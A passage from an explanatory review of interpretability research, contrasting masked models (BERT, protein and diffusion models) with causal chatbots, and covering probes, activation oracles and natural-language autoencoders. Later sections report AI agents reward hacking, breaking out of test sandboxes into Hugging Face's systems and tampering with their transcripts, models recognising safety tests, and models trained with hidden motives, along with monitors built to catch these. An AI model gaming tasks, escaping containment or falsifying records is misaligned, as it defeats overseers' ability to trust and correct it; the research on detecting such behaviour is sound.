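An autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so some of the difference in raw counts comes from having more candidates. The wider range of concepts is better evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit to study.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features from a larger protein model matched more biological concepts. It tested 476 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. A feature counted as a match if it scored above 0.5 on a measure that combines how many of its activations are correct with how much of the concept it finds. Features from the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 matched 233 concepts, while two types of autoencoder on the 8-million-parameter version matched 72 and 95. The two types did equally well on the larger model,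 so model size mattered more than autoencoder design.

Like a successful probe, a match between a feature and an annotation doesn't show that the model uses the feature. The match is even weaker evidence if the annotations helped to create the feature. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses annotations during training to make features easier to interpret, which may be useful in practice but makes a match less surprising. Interventions provide some of the missing evidence. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) mentions work that changed features to control the protein sequences a model generated.

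The same paper notes that *InterPLM* appeared in *Nature Methods* and that an autoencoder now exists for ESMC, a 6-billion-parameter model. This autoencoder represents each amino acid with 64 of 16,384 features, and anyone can download its results for 6.8 billion proteins. *PairSAE* (2026) lists five earlier papers that applied sparse autoencoders to protein language models, and extends the method to models that predict how several molecules fold together. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (August 2026) examines whether features in the smallest ESM-2 also correspond to local shapes in the folded protein.

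### Writing text by filling in blanks

Masked models have also returned to text, this time as generators. A masked diffusion language model learns to restore hidden tokens, as BERT does, but the share of hidden tokens varies. For each training text, a program picks a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and masks each token with that probability. Training then makes this quantity as large as possible, on average:

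$$\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \in S} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

As in BERT's objective, $S$ is the set of masked positions and $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged text. The new factor, $1/t$, gives each masking rate $t$ about the same total weight. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 masks about 10 tokens and multiplies their sum by 10, while a rate of 0.5 masks about 50 and multiplies their sum by 2.

BERT practises only on texts with a few gaps. A model that has practised at every rate can start from nothing but gaps, which lets it write:

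1. Put a row of mask tokens after the user's prompt.
2. Predict a token for every mask at once.
3. Keep the predictions the model is most confident about and mask the others again.
4. Repeat until no masks remain.

Working in steps helps a diffusion model fill several gaps in a sentence such as "The ___ to the cabinet ___ on the table". BERT can make mismatched guesses here, but a diffusion model can choose "key" in one step and then use it to choose "is" in the next. If it fills both gaps in the same step, its guesses can still be mismatched.

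The best-known open example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), LLaDA performed about as well as Llama 3 8B on 15 standard tasks. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a successor trained on 12 trillion tokens, notes that LLaDA was still behind the causal models Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. Dream, another common research model, was made by further training the causal model Qwen2.5 to fill in masks.

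Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, is closely related to masked models but isn't strictly one, because each block of text it generates starts as random tokens instead of masks. It adapts Gemma 4, a causal model with 26 billion parameters. It generates blocks of 256 tokens from left to right, using context from both sides within each block. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* reports speeds of up to four times those of ordinary generation.

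### Can researchers read DiffusionGemma?

Soon after the release, researchers at Google DeepMind published an audit in a forum post, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, and a longer paper, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026). They were concerned that the model passes a vector for each position from one step to the next, along with the current tokens, because these vectors could carry reasoning that nobody can read.

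To measure the possible problem, they calculated the model's opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computation between two human-interpretable points. If the vectors are unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times Gemma 4's. That figure assumes 48 steps per block, but the model normally stops after 12 to 16. If the vectors are readable, its depth is only 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

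The vectors were mostly readable. Each one is an average of the vocabulary's token vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. If the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.7 and "nine" 0.3, the vector is 0.7 times the vector for "eight" plus 0.3 times the vector for "nine". Engels and colleagues used the logit lens to remove the contribution of every token with a probability below 0.03, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a token in the final text, at the same position or up to ten places away.

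This is a favourable case for the lens because the model builds these vectors out of word vectors. Engels and colleagues struggled to make the lens work on the hidden states inside a step.

Knowing what each vector contains also doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to be given before the reasoning. By the fourth step, the model's leading answer was 9. It then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. A causal model couldn't have made this correction in place, because it can't revise a token it has already written.

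In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text therefore lacked a step the calculation had depended on.

The audit's overall result was still reassuring. Monitors that read the two models' output inferred facts about their reasoning about equally well, though these tests covered many blocks, and the diffusion model reasons from left to right between blocks. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (November 2026) is more pessimistic. It presents as a suspicion, not a measured result, that text diffusion models will produce much less legible reasoning than causal ones. The audit's measurements cover only one diffusion model.

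### Do the older methods work on diffusion models?

Probes work well on diffusion models. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained them on four such models in *Steering Without Breaking*. A linear probe on the upper layers of LLaDA classified film reviews as positive or negative with 98% accuracy, even when half the tokens were masked.

The old warning that a probe's accuracy doesn't show where a model uses information also applies to diffusion language models. In MDLM, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, probes read sentiment best at layer 8, but changing features in layers 5 to 7 had the largest effect on the sentiment of the generated text. Changes in those layers shifted the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 for layers 9 to 11. In SEDD, which has the same architecture and training data but a different objective, later layers were better for both probing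 and control. Researchers therefore have to test which layer is best for each diffusion model separately.

The logit lens gave mixed results. Applied directly to MDLM, it matched at most 8% of the final tokens. It reached 87% when used with the whole output head, which includes a part that adjusts for how much of the text is masked. In LLaDA, the direct version matched up to 100%, but that maximum includes the last layers, where the lens's output is nearly the same as the model's own prediction. LLaDA's predictions became readable only around layer 26 of 32. A similar delay may explain why Engels and colleagues had trouble with DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers.

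Induction heads have a counterpart in diffusion models too. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small causal and diffusion models with the same architecture and data. If a text contains "Daisy Finch laughed" and later "Daisy ___ laughed", an induction head in a causal model matches the second "Daisy" to the first and copies the word that followed it. A diffusion model makes its prediction at the blank, which has no word to match. One first-layer head therefore copies in information about the word on the left, and another copies in information about the word on the right. Second-layer heads then attend to a position with the same neighbours and copy its token.

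The circuit works equally well when the complete phrase comes after the blank, but it needs context on both sides to do well. On repeated random tokens, the two-layer diffusion model scored 4.39 when it could see both sides of the blank and 2.23 when it could see only the left. The causal model scored 3.46, so the diffusion model's advantage came from the extra context, not from a better copying mechanism.

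Catruna and Radoi also combined a probe with activation patching. From the model's activations at a single position, the probe could predict what share of the whole text was masked, although the input doesn't state it. Copying that information from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one made the model's prediction less certain, on average by about 40% of the difference between the two texts. Such a signal would be of little use in BERT, because its masking rate is fixed. All these models had at most three layers and no feed-forward layers, so larger ones may work differently.

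### What happens when a causal model becomes a masked one?

Models such as Dream allow a more direct comparison. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two diffusion models with the causal models they came from. For each task, it estimated which 1,000 connections between components mattered most in each model. The table gives the approximate number of these connections that each pair of models shared, calculated from their overlap scores, and the average layer of the important components.

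| Task | Pair | Shared connections | Causal: average layer | Diffusion: average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name ("Mary") | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | Llama 2 / DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Giving a later year | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | Llama 2 / DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
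| | Llama 2 / DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | Llama 2 / DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the new training keeps the old mechanism where the earlier words are enough to find the answer, and reorganises it where the model has to use the whole text. The average layers support this, since they fall sharply only in the last two tasks. The shared connections fit this conclusion less well, because Dream kept more of Qwen's connections for missing phrases than for names.

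Disabling the shared connections in the name task cut accuracy to 28%, while disabling the same number of unshared ones left it at about 92%. But these results may apply more to converted models than to masked models in general. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found that Dream behaves much like Qwen2.5 when layers are missing, and attributes this to Dream having started as a causal model. LLaDA was never a causal model, so it is a better guide to what masked training produces.

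Masked diffusion models and causal models seem to recall facts in similar ways. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to both. In both, feed-forward layers mattered at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers, and attention mattered in later layers at the answer's position. The feed-forward effect was weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests that they spread recall over more places. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapted the method to LLaDA by replacing words with mask tokens instead of adding noise, since masks are part of the model's normal input. It traced fact lookup to the early feed-forward layers, which use information that attention gathered in the first layer.

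Researchers training sparse autoencoders on masked models had to make one new decision, whether to use the hidden states at masks or at visible words. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, did both for LLaDA and Dream and obtained features that a chatbot could describe. Strengthening a feature in the deepest layer they tested also changed Dream's output more successfully than Qwen2.5's. However, they intervened at each of 30 steps, so the intervention had more chances to affect Dream's output.

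Attention patterns transferred less well, because the attention sinks in diffusion models move during generation. In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the sinks in LLaDA and Dream also differ between layers, so an attention map from a single layer or step can be misleading.

### Has the imbalance reversed?

Research on how text models compute their outputs has probably shifted toward causal models. Catruna and Radoi write that this work has focused mainly on causal models and that the study of masked diffusion models is "still emerging". Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe their framework as the first for applying sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models. It appeared in February 2026, more than two years after the first such work on causal models. Neither group counted publications, and researchers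 introducing a new topic have a reason to stress how neglected it is, but the delay would be hard to explain if interest had been equal.

The older literature on grammar still leans toward masked models, as Graichen and colleagues' review showed. Much of the interpretability work in protein research also concerns masked models.

The people who study masked models have also changed. Many now work on proteins, search or text diffusion, and they often take their methods from research on causal models. Catruna and Radoi, for example, apply a linear probe to a masked model and cite Belinkov's review of probing but no studies of BERT.

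## Why does the gap matter for explaining what a model does?

The main argument for caring about the imbalance goes like this:

1. Most of the language models that people talk to or give work to are causal.
2. Their behaviour includes writing long texts, learning from examples in a prompt, and following habits that developers instilled after pretraining.
3. Most studies of BERT asked what information a pretrained model holds.
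4. So those studies leave most of what today's models do unexplained.

Nearly all chatbots and agents are causal models, although masked models are still widely used for classification and search, and a few generators, such as DiffusionGemma, use context from both sides of a token. Most BERT papers relied on probes. Exceptions include Lasri and colleagues' work on how information about grammatical number reaches the verb and Geiger and colleagues' test of a rule about negation. But these studies explain how a model fills in a blank or picks a label, which isn't much like what an agent does when it programs unsupervised for an hour.

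The conclusion holds for BERTology's findings but not for its methods. Knowing which layer of BERT is best for tagging nouns doesn't help explain why a chatbot refused a request, but probing and its controls work on any network.

The question of what information a model holds is also still relevant. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who read only the models' answers could have concluded that it was gone.

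### Behaviour that BERT doesn't have

Induction heads partly explain how causal models learn from a prompt. Generating long text and trained habits involve things that BERT never has to do.

One example is planning a rhyme. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a tool that translates hidden states into text. Its translation of the state at the line break mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line.

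To test whether this plan affected the output, they rewrote the translation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's state at the line break. When they made the added difference strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. They judged the intervention successful only about half the time, and some lines were clumsy, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

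BERT can also guess a masked rhyme word, but someone else has written the rest of the line and decided where the blank goes. Claude had to choose a rhyme word and then write six words that led up to it.

The same paper explains why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the translated hidden states referred to that language well before the model wrote anything in it. In the Russian case, they suggested that the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

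This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A complete map of the model's circuits might not have revealed the cause, because the mistake was in the data. Explaining a trained habit can therefore require searching the training examples as well as the network. Researchers who probed pretrained BERT had little reason to search the training examples.

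### Probes as monitors

The best evidence against the argument is that probes have become a practical tool on large causal models. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, uses them to detect reward hacking, which is getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Goodfire tested three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three tests for AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, counting everything from copying a memorised solution to reasoning about hidden tests.

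To find an internal signal of cheating, Goodfire used simple artificial examples of code and compared average hidden states:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{cheating}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}$$

A monitor can then score any new hidden state $h$ by the product $w \cdot h$. Suppose the average state is (2, 5) for cheating and (2, 1) for honest work, so the difference $w$ is (0, 4). A new state of (7, 3) scores 12 and one of (7, 1) scores 4, so the first looks more like cheating. The first number in each state doesn't affect the score because its average was the same for both groups of examples.

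Goodfire's researchers then tested whether the signal was a real concept or a coincidence. They searched internet text for the passages that activated it most and found, for example, one about computers designed to do well only on speed tests. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even random directions in BERT produce top examples with an apparent theme, which is a reason for caution. But a random direction's theme could be anything. Goodfire chose its direction from examples of cheating in code, and the top passages were about cheating in other settings, which is harder to attribute to chance.

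According to Goodfire, the probes also catch cases that a monitor of the models' written reasoning misses, and they work well on data outside their training set. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well they work because reward hacking is so common. Where 96% of attempts involve cheating, a monitor that always raises the alarm is right 96% of the time. BERT researchers compared part-of-speech probes with a simple list of words and their usual tags for the same reason.

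In ordinary use, serious misbehaviour is presumably much rarer, and false alarms become the main difficulty. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains it, and a probe catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million transcripts, the probe flags 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Goodfire mentions a recent Anthropic investigation of 481 million transcripts. At the same error rate, a probe would raise about 4.8 million false alarms on that many.

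One solution is to have a slower system check the alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Probes are "Layer 0", followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation, and finally human staff. Starting with probes makes sense because the model has already computed the hidden states, and a linear probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number in them. Goodfire says that having a second language model judge every output is slow and prohibitively expensive.

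Labelled examples are still hard to replace. Shone and Dunlap tried using single neurons from feed-forward layers to detect harmful text, a method that requires no training. They chose neurons based on which texts activated them and what they contributed to the output. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A probe can detect a behavior without explaining it. If a probe for reward hacking indicates that an agent is probably cheating, a company can stop the agent. But to find out why the agent started cheating, someone has to investigate the task, the prompt and the training.

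### What written reasoning leaves out

Modern models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which BERT never did. This gives investigators another source of evidence, but it isn't always enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened.

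Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's only evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board. The agents had researched how to falsify or delete their transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR also couldn't run the main model again. METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

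The incident is weaker evidence that written reasoning fails as a warning. According to OpenAI's report, its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. The lack of internal evidence mattered more afterwards, when investigators wanted to know why the agents acted as they did.

### Turning hidden states into text

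Researchers use a probe to answer one question chosen in advance, usually with a label. Several groups have instead tried to get answers in ordinary language. In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about hidden states and described it as a more expressive kind of probe.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. ("Activations" is their word for hidden states.) An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training, and it works like this:

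1. Run the original model on a text and save some of its hidden states from one layer.
2. Write a question for the oracle, with a placeholder token for each saved state, such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, add the saved states to its own hidden states at the placeholders.
4. Let the oracle answer the question.

Hidden states from different layers can have very different lengths, so the third step rescales each saved state $v$ to match the oracle's own state $h$:

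$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, the oracle receives (6, 8) on top of its own state.

The training data had about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about instructions the model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, or predicted the tokens just before or after the saved states. Training took 10 hours on a single GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters.

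Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. Each of 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but never output it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On versions of Llama 3.3 70B that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the success rates were 59% and 52%.

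The oracles had a strong competitor in a much cruder method, which made the model continue a message that began with words like "The secret is". Methods of this kind don't use the model's internals, yet the oracles matched or beat the best of them on only two of the three secret-keeping tests.

An oracle is a whole language model, so it is a far more powerful probe than the probes Hewitt and Liang worried about. Its training also teaches it to recover nearby words from hidden states. When it labels a film review positive, it may have reconstructed part of the review and classified that text itself, whether or not the model being studied had done so. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem because the word isn't in the text. A natural control is to ask the oracle the same question about the original Gemma, which has no secret word, and count how often the oracle names the word anyway.

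*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also identifies problems with the training, in both the question dataset and the task of predicting nearby tokens. It proposes partial fixes, including better conversations, hidden states from several layers at once, and a stronger signal at the placeholders.

### Checking a translation by reversing it

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the right answer to a question about what a model is planning. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the couplet, a natural language autoencoder, gets around this with two copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, turns a hidden state $h$ into a text. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to rebuild $h$. Training rewards texts that lead to a good reconstruction $\hat{h}$, measured by

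$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their texts left out a fair amount of what distinguishes one hidden state from another.

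Text can score well here without being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle learn a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discouraged this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language.

The translations still contain invented details. One translation for the couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. The errors tend to stay close to the subject, so the translation of a passage about a historical dynasty might falsely claim that the passage mentions a particular king. A claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the translations of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the translations and check them by other means.

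They also used the method to study whether Claude recognises safety tests. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the test reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the translations contained signs of such recognition:

| Setting | Share with signs of recognising a test |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% of the time |
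| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations on Claude's website | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never mentioned a test in its own text. The low figure for real conversations is a useful baseline, but real conversations differ from coding tests in many ways. For a closer comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, and the signs became less common.

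Even this can't fully separate what the model had inferred from what the verbaliser inferred. The verbaliser is a copy of the same model, and the hidden states contain information about the scenario, so the verbaliser might be the one that detects that a scenario is artificial. Neither would detect this in a more realistic scenario. Training reduces the problem somewhat, because a comment is rewarded only if it helps to rebuild the hidden state. Interventions like the one on the rhyme are better evidence, because changing the state in line with the translation changes what the model writes.

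An unreliable translation can still be useful to an auditor who only needs ideas to follow up. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

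### Old mistakes on new models

Many studies of BERT compared it with a copy that had random weights, because early probing without this comparison had given misleading results. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many badly designed probes appeared to find more information in random word vectors than in trained ones. They regard sparse autoencoders as probes that need no labels, and argue that much of the old criticism of probing also applies to them.

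A recent result supports them. Researchers often have a chatbot describe a sparse autoencoder's feature, then score the description by how well it predicts which new texts activate the feature. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that these scores can be high even on random structure. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Comparing it with the score for a random network, as BERT researchers did with their probes, would show how much of it depends on training.

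Joshi and colleagues also mention cases where a probe predicts a property accurately, but pushing the hidden states in the probe's direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. BERT researchers had encountered a version of this problem before 2022.

Some researchers working on causal models did take these lessons into account. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the field identified many of the problems itself, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up their case studies with separate methods. The harm from ignoring the lessons is easier to see in individual claims that lacked a baseline than in the field as a whole.

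### Is any causal model good enough?

The gap would remain if researchers studied GPT-2 small instead of BERT, because GPT-2 small was not trained as a chatbot and is far smaller than the largest current models, which have trillions of parameters. Results also differ between causal models. The name circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small looked different in GPT-2 medium, and the logit lens failed in much of GPT-Neo.

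Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the whole field drew wrong conclusions from an unrepresentative early model. Much of the first work on circuits used InceptionV1, an image classifier with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Many took this as evidence for superposition, which became the usual reason for training sparse autoencoders. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

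Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the result concerns an image model. But Shone and Dunlap make a similar argument about language models in their companion article, where they found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the hidden state at once. Korznikov and colleagues' results point the other way, since a chatbot's descriptions of neurons in their ordinary small model did only slightly better than guessing. That model was trained on children's stories, so the disagreement may be another case of small models being misleading.

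Some findings do carry over between causal models. Researchers first saw the plan to end with "rabbit" in Claude Haiku 3.5, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found it in Opus 4.6. Activation Oracles worked on fine-tuned models even though their training included only the original models. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons had after pretraining, which is encouraging for anyone who studies pretrained models to understand chatbots.

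However, these comparisons all involve closely related models, and most of the fine-tuning was narrow. They support studying one version of a model to learn about the next, but they provide little evidence about whether a circuit in GPT-2 small exists in a model thousands of times larger.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Both of the best-known industry teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions they could measure. They wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters most, which involves large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. As an example of the new approach, they described how Anthropic's team altered the hidden states of Claude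 Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being tested.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described its own change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

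A complete account had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives two practical reasons for the change. First, newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

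Monitoring a model and investigating its behavior call for different evidence. A monitor has to detect signs of something like deception in a hidden state, which is close to what BERT researchers asked about grammar. An investigator wants to know whether a change in the hidden states would have changed what the model did on a particular occasion. Joshi and colleagues place these counterfactual questions at the top of a ladder of causal claims, above correlations and the average effects of interventions. They consider the answers largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data.

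Lindsey considers translating hidden states into text one of the more promising directions, and Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools. In May 2026, Anthropic still described its autoencoders as impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every hidden state they translate. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.
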